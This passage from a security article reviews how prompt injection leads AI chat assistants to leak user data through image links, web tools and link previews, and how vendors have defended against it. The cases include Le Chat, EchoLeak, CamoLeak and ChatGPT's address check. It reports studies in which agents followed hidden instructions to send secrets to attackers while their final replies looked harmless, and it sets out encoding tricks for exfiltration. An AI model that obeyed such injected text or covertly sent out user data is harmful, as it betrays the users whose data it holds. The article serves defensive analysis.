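Alice can't tell what the prompt does, but the vendor's software can examine it before the model answers. Whether this helps depends on how such a prompt differs from legitimate prompts. Understanding why a model can follow an unreadable prompt gives some clues about those differences.

### Why a model can follow gibberish

Some of the foreign fragments in the optimized prompts of 2024 keep part of the original meaning.

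In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took ordinary, harmless requests and collected 100 of a model's answers to each. They then used GCG to search for a different prompt that would make the same answers likely. For a request to name two ways to aerate soil, the search returned a string that contains "aerate soil" and "ways" among scraps of other words. The string lacks the word "two" but includes "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

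To measure how closely a new prompt $p$ imitates the original $p^*$, they compared the probabilities that the model gives to the answers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ after each prompt:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(a_i \mid p^*) - \log P(a_i \mid p)\right]$$

The distance is zero if the two prompts have the same effect. The garbled soil prompt scored 3.7, making it a better imitation than a readable prompt that GPT-4 had guessed from the same answers, which scored 19.4. Across 100 requests, the search beat GPT-4's guess about 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens, and 92% of the time when it started from the guess.

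The prompts also worked on models that weren't used to optimize them. The group optimized 100 prompts on Vicuna, a small open-weight model, and had GPT-4 grade other models' replies. Gemini Pro faithfully answered 75 of the original requests, GPT-4 answered 62 and Claude 3 Haiku answered 36. If the prompts exploited a quirk in Vicuna's weights, they should have failed on most of these models.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested comprehension more directly in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a short passage, added exclamation marks, and searched for a version that two small models could translate back into the original. Then they asked various models ordinary questions about the unreadable version. One set of passages described things that don't exist, so no model could answer from memory. The other set was simple arithmetic problems.

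| Correct answers | Readable passage | Shuffled words | Optimized gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, invented facts | 98% | 61% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B, invented facts | 97% | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3 70B, arithmetic | 100% | 38% | 75% |

GPT-4o reached 61% with loose keywords alone, and the search recovered most of the rest. Performance dropped more on arithmetic, probably because the answer depends on which number belongs to which object. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words. Models without chat training could also do this, though less well, so the ability isn't just a side effect of training assistants to handle messy messages.

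Researchers disagree about how much of the gibberish matters. In 2023, Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder and found that this usually changed the output more than it did in an ordinary prompt, suggesting that nearly every token mattered. But Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, deleted tokens one at a time and found that one token, often a punctuation mark, had a very large effect while most had little. They report that *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) also found many filler tokens and a heavy reliance on the last one. Both results may hold because the tests differed. A placeholder adds something odd to the prompt, whereas deletion only removes a token, and the 2023 test covered only the first six positions.

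The 2025 work also reports two findings that could help a filter. Optimized prompts use tokens that are rare in the model's training data, and they produce a distinct pattern in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Simple classifiers could tell optimized prompts from natural ones using a small selection of these numbers. A vendor could run such a classifier on its own model. However, the researchers compared gibberish with the natural prompts it imitated, and a real filter would also have to handle program code, tables and messages in three languages.

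### The threshold that fits the paper's own prompts

A perplexity filter flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a set threshold. It needs no training and adds little computation, because the model already computes the required probabilities when it processes the text.

Fu and colleagues measured perplexity with Llama 3.1 70B, mainly to show that their prompts were hard to read. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the average surprise per token, measured in nats.

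| Text | Perplexity | Average surprise per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | under 10 | under 2.3 nats |
| Six plain English attack prompts | 110 to 616 | 4.7 to 6.4 nats |
| Optimized personal data prompt used on Le Chat | 7,489 | 8.9 nats |
| All twelve optimized prompts | 1,905 to 56,927 | 7.6 to 10.9 nats |

Any threshold between 616 and 1,905, such as 1,000, would catch all twelve optimized prompts and none of the plain English ones. That looks like a comfortable margin.

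Catching unreadable prompts is weak evidence that a filter stops the attack, because plain English prompts can carry it out too. One of them made Le Chat write a valid link in 44% of conversations, and the filter would let it through. The filter would also pass the rough English text that the search for the Le Chat prompt started from. That text has a perplexity of 128 and already worked in most trials on Mistral Nemo.

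Lowering the perplexity threshold to 100 would catch all 18 prompts, but probably many legitimate messages too. Short instructions tend to score higher than running prose because the model has little context for predicting the next word, and a web address or a line of code raises the score further. Fu and colleagues didn't measure false alarms on code, mixed-language text or harmless optimized prompts. Their search also didn't optimize for low perplexity, so the scores don't show how low an attacker could get it.

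A further difficulty is that Alice pastes the prompt together with her letter. Suppose that the prompt has 60 tokens at 8.9 nats each and the letter has 600 tokens at 2.3 nats. The average over the whole message is

$$\frac{60 \times 8.9 + 600 \times 2.3}{660} = 2.9 \text{ nats}$$

which is a perplexity of about 18. The letter has hidden the prompt from the filter.

The remedy is to score short stretches of text separately and use the worst score. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a filter of this kind, which worked best with stretches of 20 tokens. The Google DeepMind researchers tested perplexity filtering on emails containing three kinds of attack text. One method, Beam Search, adds a string of strange tokens, much as GCG does. In the other two, a language model writes and improves the attack in ordinary language.

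With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected none of the readable attacks. In the comparison of window sizes, the 20-token version reached a 90.5% detection rate at the same false alarm rate. On Gemini 2.0, the best readable attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with a perplexity filter in place.

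Google DeepMind calls a false alarm rate of 1% high. If 100 of a million messages contained an unreadable attack, a filter with that rate that caught 70% of attacks would flag 70 attacks and about 10,000 harmless messages. A vendor could hardly refuse to answer all of these, but it could show a warning instead. That might be enough to deter someone like Alice, who has no strong reason to use that particular prompt.

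### Fluent attacks and harmless gibberish

Fu and colleagues doubt that perplexity filters are reliable. They argue that a prompt can hide its purpose from people and still have low perplexity, and that harmless prompts can have high perplexity.

Researchers had already tried to make optimized prompts more fluent. In 2023, Melamed and colleagues changed their search to penalize prompts to which the model assigned low probability. The resulting prompts contained fewer strange tokens but imitated the original prompts less well. For jailbreaks, AdvPrompter (2024) instead trained a language model to write readable additions to a forbidden request, so the fluency came from that model.

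More recent tests show that the filter handles fluent attacks poorly. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector at five thresholds on 3,000 records of jailbreaks written in normal language. The detector flagged none of them at any threshold, although 346 of the jailbreaks had succeeded.

*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) examined prompts that make a model produce excessively long replies. It set the filter's threshold using 735 messages from real users, which are closer to Alice's situation than a collection of emails is. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the filter flagged every prompt that came from a random search. A third of the successful prompts that a language model had helped make more natural got past the filter.

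None of these attacks had to extract personal data, and the results show only that fluent text can pass the filter. Fu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a prompt can get past both the filter and a careful reader. If attackers can't do both with the same prompt, a perplexity filter would force them back to plain English, which wouldn't hide the prompt's purpose as the unreadable text found by the search did. This would protect only users who read a prompt before running it.

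The argument about harmless gibberish is easier to confirm. The garbled soil prompt is an example, though it is contrived and few people need to send anything like it. False alarms on everyday text are a bigger problem. Google DeepMind says code, web addresses and mathematics are likely to cause them, and doubts that one threshold would suit all subjects.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found a case in which hostile text was more predictable than ordinary text. It compared ordinary passages with documents that an attacker plants to spoil the answers of an assistant that looks things up. In one collection, the ordinary passages had a mean perplexity (lower means more predictable) of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, so some scored far above the mean. The planted documents clustered around 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore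 mostly have removed ordinary passages. Perplexity distinguished the two groups little better than chance, scoring 0.548 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Detectors trained on known attacks

Many vendors use a detector, a smaller model trained on examples of injections and harmless text to estimate whether a new text is an attack. In principle it can recognize readable attacks, which a perplexity filter can't. Its weakness is false alarms, and their rate varies greatly.

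*Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026) ran detectors on harmless tool outputs, the text that an assistant gets back when it searches a mailbox or looks up a booking. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. ProtectAI v2, a widely available detector, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. A task usually involves several outputs, so in the first benchmark these false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one confirmed a password change.

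Some detectors did well in this test. The two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% and 0.0% of the outputs in the first benchmark. But the same product had a false alarm rate of 15% in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which uses harmless texts that touch on security. *LongPIBench* tested it on long documents, and it flagged 41% of harmless résumés and 95% of harmless emails. The studies may not have used the same version or settings, but a vendor evidently can't rely on a single published figure.

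Other detectors in *LongPIBench* were useless on long documents. One flagged every résumé, with or without an attack, and another flagged none. Prompt Guard, the older Meta detector, raised no false alarms on résumés but missed 42% of the attacks.

*PIDS-Bench* found no threshold at which any of its own trained detectors combined strong overall accuracy with a false alarm rate of 10% or less on the difficult harmless texts. For about a third of the texts they wrongly flagged, the detectors put the probability of an attack above 90%. General safety classifiers raised fewer false alarms than detectors trained on injections, but caught far fewer attacks.

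*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that defences trained mostly on attacks learn shortcuts, such as the position of an instruction, certain trigger words or the topic, and then reject harmless text that shares these features. This may explain the result for the password message, which fits the pattern.

There is less evidence on how well such detectors catch gibberish. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, the ProtectAI detector flagged random-looking prompts about three times as often as more natural ones, which suggests that strangeness makes a prompt easier to detect. Google DeepMind tested a general safety classifier, which caught 95.7% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro but also flagged 31.1% of harmless emails. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it caught 71.1% of the attacks and flagged 82.1% of the harmless emails.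 Those emails were spam, which may explain the false positives, since the classifier was built to find objectionable content.

Asking Gemini itself whether the text contained an injection worked better. Pro caught all the Beam Search attacks with 2% false alarms, and Flash caught 68.6% with no false alarms. But detection depended heavily on how the question described prompt injection, ranging from 22.8% to 81.6% across three descriptions.

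A vendor can also rewrite a suspicious text instead of judging it. When another model paraphrased the incoming emails, Beam Search's success rate fell from 84.4% to 0% on Flash and from 99.4% to 0.8% on Pro. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but replaces the odd tokens the attack depends on. The meaning of readable attacks survives paraphrasing, and the most resistant of these attacks still succeeded in 40% of cases on Flash and 36.4% on Pro. Summaries of harmless emails didn't get worse, but the researchers expect complicated prompts to lose detail. In Alice's case, the paraphraser would also rewrite the letter she wants polished.

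### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can train the assistant's own model to ignore instructions inserted into a document. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) trains a model on examples containing such instructions and rewards it for carrying out the user's request instead. In an earlier version, SecAlign, the inserted instruction always came at the end of the document, so the model learned to ignore whatever came last, including legitimate requests from the user. *Meta-SecAlign* therefore puts the instruction at the beginning in half of the attacked examples and at the end in the other half, so that the model has to learn which part of the input is untrusted.

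Training a model to resist injected instructions can work very well. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that injections demanding immediate action succeeded in 18.7% of cases on a model without this training and in none on Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model. But when the injection told the model to wait for a later message from the user, the attack still succeeded in 11.8% of cases. By the time that message arrived, the injected instruction was part of the conversation history, and the message itself was harmless.

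Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with correct responses. The attack success rate was about 47 percentage points lower on average than for Gemini 2.0, and it fell most for unreadable attacks. When the goal was to send a passport number by email, the success rate of Beam Search, an unreadable attack, fell from 74.8% to 4.2%. When the goal was to send it through a calendar entry, the rate fell from 98.6% to 0%. The success rate of the strongest readable attack fell only from 99.8% to 53.6% by email and from 100% to 94.6% by calendar.

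Adaptive attacks have beaten many of these defences. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that SecAlign was less effective than its developers had reported and made the model less useful.

Alice's case poses a more basic problem because she pasted the attacker's text into her own message. Both kinds of training teach the model to distrust outside text and obey the user, so neither teaches it to treat her message as an injection. An interface could mark pasted text as untrusted, but Alice pasted the prompt because she wanted the assistant to follow it. A model that ignored such text would also ignore the good shared prompts.

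A perplexity filter doesn't have this weakness, because it scores the text regardless of who sent it. A rule about the action itself could also help. Google DeepMind added a warning at the end of the input that told the model not to reveal private information, and the success rate of the strongest readable calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The researchers tested the warning only against text the assistant had fetched, and they point out that it would get in the way of users who want to share their details with someone. Vendors can also block external images, which doesn't require recognizing the prompt.

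## What vendors changed in the way chats load images

Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the attack on Le Chat on 9 September 2024. Mistral's staff replied promptly and rated the vulnerability medium severity. On 13 September they stopped Le Chat from displaying external images, and the researchers confirmed that this fixed the leak.

Mistral's brief entry for that day in its *Changelog* (2026) mentions a mitigation against an obfuscated prompt and credits Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes with reporting it. The detail about images comes from the researchers. Mistral adds that the attack worked only if users willingly pasted the prompt and supplied personal data, and that it affected no users.

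Mistral doesn't explain how it knew this, and a lack of complaints would prove little, because a victim like Alice wouldn't notice the theft.

The remark about pasting was fair at the time. Le Chat gained web search on 18 November 2024, according to the changelog. After that, a stranger's instructions could reach the model through a web page, as they had in Bing Chat, which would have made an image-link leak easier to trigger. Mistral had already closed the image-link route two months earlier.

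ChatGLM's developers were slower to respond. Fu and colleagues first wrote to them on 18 September and tried several channels, including a public issue on GLM-4's GitHub page. Shortly before the researchers finished their paper, the developers told them that work on the problem had started. A limited search found no announcement of a fix, so it's unclear whether ChatGLM's users got one.

### Why the wording of the prompt stopped mattering

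Mistral's change takes effect after the model has written its reply. In the example of Marta Lind, the model can still follow the prompt and write her name and city into a web address. But the interface no longer renders it as an image, so the browser sends no request and her details don't reach the attacker's log.

An optimized prompt could therefore score 100% for syntax correctness on Le Chat today and still leak nothing through images. The same is true whether the attacker used plain English, gibberish or an altered picture. A text filter has to recognize each new prompt, but this rule only requires checking whether an image comes from the vendor's own server.

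The change prevents thefts that require no action from the user after sending the message, but the prompt still controls the reply. Alice still wouldn't get a better cover letter, and an attacker could have the model write an ordinary link with a harmless caption in the hope that she clicks on it.

As a result, users no longer see pictures from other websites. If someone asks about a bird, the assistant can't show a photograph from the site where it found the answer, so the user has to follow a link to see it. This is a small loss for an assistant that mostly produces text. The rule still allows pictures that the vendor serves itself, such as the generated images that Le Chat began to offer in November 2024.

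### Removing addresses from the reply

In 2024, the software behind Meta AI removed any web address that the model generated. This blocks both image links and clickable links, so an attacker can't trick the user into clicking one. But it also stops the assistant from linking to its sources or to a form that the user needs.

Meta also limited the tools its assistant could use. According to Fu and colleagues, Meta AI could use only Wolfram Alpha, a calculation and reference service, and search a fixed set of websites. They agree that such limits protect users but doubt that they are a good long-term choice, because they make the assistant less useful.

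Removing addresses works only if the software recognizes all of them. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and the image still loads if the software misses a form that the chat interface accepts.

EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past two defences that depended on recognizing something hostile in a text. This business version of Copilot can draw on a user's work data. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how a single crafted email could make it send data to an outsider without the victim clicking on anything. The email got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to spot injected instructions, and the attack then got around link redaction, which was supposed to remove dangerous links from the reply.

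The security company Field Effect lists chat histories, documents and files on SharePoint (Microsoft's document storage for companies) among the data at risk. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale, and cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in real attacks.

Microsoft's repair took much longer than Mistral's. Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, reported it in January 2025. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft reportedly had a fix ready by April but held it back when its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. Field Effect dates the fix on Microsoft's servers to May, and Microsoft published its advisory in June. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft classed the flaw as critical and told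 customers they didn't need to do anything.

Rehberger's ChatGPT attack of April 2023 already sent data out without a click, so EchoLeak was less new than TechSpot's headline made it sound. The same kind of leak was more serious in EchoLeak because its target could read far more than one conversation.

### A list that the browser enforces

A website can send the browser a content security policy that lists the servers from which its pages may load images. The browser requests an image only if the image's server is on the list. The model can't influence the list, and how it writes the link doesn't matter, because the browser checks the server after the interface has turned the link into an image.

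Microsoft used such a policy for Bing Chat in May 2023, about a month after Rehberger's report. The policy generally prevented the chat from loading images, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. By June 2024, GitHub had similarly disabled images from untrusted domains in Copilot Chat, its assistant for programmers, according to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*.

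An allowlist lets through every request to the servers on it, and a large company's domains host many services. In 2023, Bard loaded images only from Google's own domains, but Rehberger still received the leaked data because he found a way to record the requests on a Google server. A longer list makes it more likely that one of its servers will store or forward what an attacker sends.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) raises the related problem of redirects. A trusted site can immediately forward a visitor to another site, so a check of only the first domain would miss the real destination. Browsers apply a content security policy to redirect destinations too, so the problem mainly concerns checks in the vendor's own software, such as those made when an assistant opens a web page with a tool.

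OpenAI also objects that strict lists cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. This is a good argument against a short list for web browsing, because users want to visit many kinds of sites. It is weaker for images in a chat, because the interface can leave out a picture without asking the user.

A browser's list also protects only people who use the browser version. A phone app needs its own check, and vendors have forgotten to add one. Long after Claude's 2023 image-link leak was fixed, a researcher found that Claude's iOS app could still leak data through image addresses. Anthropic had fixed the app by 17 December 2024, according to the researcher's announcement (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI likewise left its first image check out of ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

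### Loading images through the vendor's proxy

An image proxy is a server that fetches pictures for the user's browser. Marta's browser would ask the vendor's proxy for the image, and the proxy would request it from the attacker's server. The attacker's log would then show the vendor's IP address instead of hers. But if the proxy fetches any URL it receives, the attacker would still get her name and city from the URL's path.

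GitHub's proxy, Camo, is stricter. When someone puts an external image on a GitHub page, GitHub replaces the image's address with a signed one on its own domain. Camo rejects addresses without a valid signature. A language model can't produce the signature, so it can't create a working address that contains someone's data.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher found a way around this in Copilot Chat in June 2025. The attacker prepared signed image addresses, each standing for one character. Hidden instructions made Copilot display the images that spelled out a secret, such as a password. Every address was genuine and pointed to GitHub's own server, and none contained private data. The attacker could read the secret by seeing which images Copilot requested.

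Copilot works with its user's permissions, so it could reach source code and secrets in private repositories. Legit Security gives the vulnerability a CVSS score of 9.6. The researcher reported it through HackerOne, a platform that passes such reports on to companies, and GitHub responded by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. According to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*, GitHub did this on 14 August and also blocked this use of Camo. GitHub had allowed images from domains it trusted for a year before that, and its new rule is stricter than Mistral's.

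The public learned of the attack in October. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an 8 October entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, classes the case as an incident. Its explanation refers to a risk of a breach and potential harm, so the label isn't evidence that anyone lost data.

### Checking whether an address was already public

OpenAI wanted to keep external images, so from December 2023 ChatGPT's interface checked with one of OpenAI's servers that an image was "safe" before displaying it, as Willison reported at the time. OpenAI didn't explain how the check worked. Rehberger worked out part of it by experiment, found ways around it, and presented some of them at Black Hat Europe in 2024. Further changes around August 2025 stopped those attacks.

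In January 2026 OpenAI published the rule for when ChatGPT may load a web address by itself, whether for an image or a web page. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records public web addresses much as a search engine does, without access to any user's conversations. ChatGPT may load an address by itself only if that exact address is in the crawler's index. Otherwise, it has to try another site or warn the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

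This works because the crawler can't have visited an address that the model has only just composed. Nobody had published a link ending in "Marta%20Lind/Bergen" before Marta's chat, so the link fails the check even if the attacker's home page is in the index, and it would fail on a famous site too. An old photograph on an obscure blog still loads, because the check doesn't consider the domain's reputation.

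Rehberger describes one exception on Embrace The Red. As he understands it, ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the rest of the chat if the user typed it into a message. This is reasonable for people who want the assistant to read a particular page, but less reassuring in Alice's case, because her message contains any addresses the attacker put into the prompt. The link containing her phone number would still fail the check, since the model writes that link later.

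The weak point is the same one that CamoLeak exploited. If an attacker has $k$ different addresses in the index, the choice of one address can convey up to

$$\log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

of information. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, this is about 5.2 bits, and "Bergen" takes six requests. Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably has that many pages in the index already. With 4,096 addresses, each request can convey 12 bits, enough to pick out one city from a list of 4,096. Two addresses are enough for the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user has mentioned an illness.

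In practice such a leak is slow and error-prone. A browser usually keeps a copy of a picture it has just loaded and doesn't request it again, so the second "e" in "Bergen" might never reach the attacker's log. Requests can also arrive in the wrong order. Rehberger suggests that OpenAI block repeat requests, either by storing each response for a few minutes or by barring ChatGPT from opening the same address twice in a session. He hadn't tested whether OpenAI already does this. Either measure would make it harder to spell out a long text, but the single request that identifies a city would still get through.

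The attacker's prompt would also have to teach the model the code and make it translate a name character by character without mistakes. This is a harder target for a gradient search than copying a name into a link, which is all the Le Chat prompts had to make a model do. No published experiment has tried to find such a prompt with a search like Fu and colleagues'.

OpenAI's approach requires an index of the public web, which most makers of chat software don't have. Users see warnings for addresses that are new, private or rarely linked, and many of these are harmless. The warning also leaves the decision to the user, and someone who has just pasted in an unreadable prompt may well approve a link without being able to tell whether it is safe.

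OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. It makes no promise about a web page's content or what that content might persuade the user to do. The check also appears to have missed a leak. In February 2026, weeks after OpenAI's post, the test in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* extracted a fictitious user's date of birth from ChatGPT through its web tool. Either the check didn't apply to that request or the address passed it. Rehberger had warned about the first possibility, because a developer adding a feature at OpenAI may not know the check exists.

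The table compares the designs.

| Design | What it stops | What it lets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No external images | Image requests to outside servers | Links that the user clicks | Pictures from other sites |
| Removing generated addresses | Image links and ordinary links | Addresses in a form that the software misses | Sources and useful links |
| Allowlist in the browser | Images from unlisted servers | Requests to listed servers that an attacker can use | Pictures from unlisted sites, and upkeep of the list |
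| Proxy with signed addresses | Addresses made up during the chat | Addresses signed beforehand | A server that fetches every picture |
| Check for public addresses | Addresses that the crawler hasn't seen | A coded choice among public addresses | A web index, and warnings about harmless links |

If a vendor's users don't need external images, blocking them is the safest option in the table and the simplest to build. The other designs allow some images or links, and the attacks of 2023 and 2025 exploited those exceptions.

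### How long the repairs took

| Product | Found or reported | Repaired | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | May 2023 | no rating published |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | in part in December 2023, further in August 2025 | no rating published |
| Le Chat | 9 September 2024 | 13 September 2024 | medium |
| ChatGLM | 18 September 2024 | unknown | no rating published |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | May 2025 | critical, 9.3 |
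| GitHub Copilot Chat (CamoLeak) | June 2025 | 14 August 2025 | critical, 9.6 |

Mistral needed only four days for its fix because it removed a feature. OpenAI wanted to keep the feature and was still revising its check more than two years after the first report. Rehberger recalls that OpenAI also had little interest in fixing the problem in early 2023. Microsoft had to address several weaknesses at once in EchoLeak.

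The ratings aren't strictly comparable. Mistral rated its own flaw "medium", whereas the two scores come from public accounts by the companies that found the flaws, and those companies have an interest in high scores. But the flaws did differ in severity. A Le Chat user had to paste in the attacker's prompt, and the attack could expose one conversation. In EchoLeak the attacker only had to send an email, and the assistant could search a company's documents.

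### Leaks that don't need an image

Writing about the attack on Le Chat, Willison said that all chat interfaces should lock down Markdown images as Mistral had. He had explained why in an earlier post on Copilot Chat. A chat interface has a data leak if it handles private data, takes in text from untrusted sources, and displays Markdown images. Removing any one of the three would close the leak, but an assistant without private data or outside text is of little use, so the images are the obvious thing to give up.

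The usual reply is that an attacker who can no longer leak data through images can use another route. Fu and colleagues had already shown this in 2024 with prompts that made GLM-4 send keywords through its browser tool.

Link previews in messaging apps can also leak data, and the assistant's maker may not control them. When someone posts a link in Slack, a workplace chat service, Slack fetches the page to show a preview. If an assistant posts a link containing private data, that fetch sends the data to the linked site before anyone clicks, as Willison explained in August 2024. Blocking all outside images in the assistant's own interface doesn't prevent this, because Slack makes the request. Rehberger noted that an app can switch off previews for the messages it posts. People then see a bare link, which is a minor drawback, but the app's developer has to know about the setting. PromptArmor,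 a security company, has since warned about the same risk with AI agents that people talk to through messaging apps.

Previews can also bring malicious instructions into an assistant. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that automatically reads a page's title, description and text when a user mentions the page's address. They placed a secret in the assistant's context and hid an instruction there on the page, in its title, description or text, or in the text of a link. The user asked only for a summary, but the hidden instruction was to send the secret to another server with the assistant's web tool.

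The experiment covered four hiding places, with and without redirects, and with the secret whole or split into four pieces. It included 30 runs of each of the 16 combinations. In 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%, at least one request reached the attacker's server. In 95% of those 423 runs, the assistant's final reply looked harmless. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the assistant never contacted that server.

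Splitting the secret made each request look less suspicious but made the attack less reliable. Requests arrived in 238 of 240 runs when the secret was whole and in 185 of 240 when it was split. The figure of 185 may overstate what the attacker got, because the first request contained recognizable secret data in only 26.3% of the split runs, compared with 96.7% of the others.

The experiment favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view of the model, the system prompt was minimal, and the model was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, which is small and old by the standards of 2026. The figure of 88.1% therefore describes this test assistant and doesn't predict the rate for a commercial one. The comparison of defences is more useful, because Lan and colleagues kept the attack the same and changed only the protection, with 30 runs for each:

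| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 56.7% |
| Allowlist for the web tool | 0% |

With the allowlist, the model attempted the request in all 30 runs and the software blocked it each time. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen a server that clearly wasn't on the list. They caution that a real attacker could send the data through a listed site that has been hijacked or that redirects elsewhere. Still, as with images, the model followed the attacker's instructions but the data didn't leak.

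Three other network and content checks also brought the leaks to zero, but these results are less reliable. One check blocked addresses containing certain words, including "collect", which appeared in the attack's example address, so an attacker could avoid the block by using a different word. With the two filters that looked for secrets in the address, the model attempted a request in only 23.3% and 0% of runs, compared with 100% without a defence. A filter that inspects requests after the model has made them should not reduce how often the model makes them, so something else in the set-up must have changed.

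Some models attempt such requests far more often than others. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, gave an agent a tool for reading web pages and a company database containing a secret about a fictional project. A user asked the agent to summarize a blog post that contained an attacker's instructions in white text on a white background. The instructions were to look up the secret and open a web address containing it.

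The researchers used 89 attack texts in 12 versions each, which made 1,068 attempts per model, with no defences beyond the model itself.

| Model | Attempts that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% |

Model size didn't explain the differences, and models from the same company tended to score alike. Rall and colleagues credit training, particularly OpenAI's practice of teaching its models to rank instructions by source. This is plausible, but a small model may also score zero because it can't complete one of the attack's several steps, not because it resisted. The tests also used known attack texts and tried each version once, so even a model with no failures in 1,068 attempts could fail against a new text or a more persistent attacker.

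Disguising the instructions made the attacks less successful. The unaltered texts worked in more than 12% of attempts across all models, and the success rate fell as the text was changed more. Base64, which Greshake's group had used successfully on Bing Chat in 2023, now almost never worked. This suggests that an attacker whose text is already invisible to the user has little to gain from also making it unreadable. The result doesn't contradict the gains that Fu and colleagues measured on Le Chat, because these disguises were mechanical and didn't use the model's own probabilities, as a gradient search does.

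In both studies, the agent's own software sent the request, so a rule that governs what the user's browser displays would not apply to it. OpenAI's check for public addresses does apply to pages that ChatGPT opens. An allowlist can also cover a web tool, but only if the vendor adds it there separately.

Even checking every web address would miss some leaks. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes a tool for AI agents. The tool's name and description lead the agent to choose it and to hand over the user's prompt or conversation as input. The agent is supposed to contact the tool, because the user installed it, and a list of permitted servers can't check what data the agent sends.

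The reply to Willison is correct, but vendors still have good reason to restrict outside images. In a chat assistant without tools, these images are the main way a user can lose data without clicking anything, and restricting them was enough to end the attack on Le Chat. An assistant that can also open pages, post messages or call other services needs a comparable limit on each of these actions.

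### What the vendors' rules cover in 2026

OpenAI still lets ChatGPT automatically load outside images and pages if their exact addresses were already public. In May 2026, The Hacker News observed that ChatGPT loaded images from pages it had just summarized, which is consistent with this rule if the addresses of those images were in OpenAI's index. OpenAI describes the address check as one of several defenses, along with training against prompt injection, monitoring and continued attacks by its own testers.

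Mistral's changelog has no later entry about loading external images as of October 2026. On 28 May 2026, Le Chat became the Chat mode of a larger product called Vibe. Vibe's Work mode adds skills, scheduled tasks and connectors to other services, so the assistant can reach more of a user's data, through more channels, than Le Chat could when Fu and colleagues tested it. The changelog doesn't describe any limits on the addresses these functions may contact.
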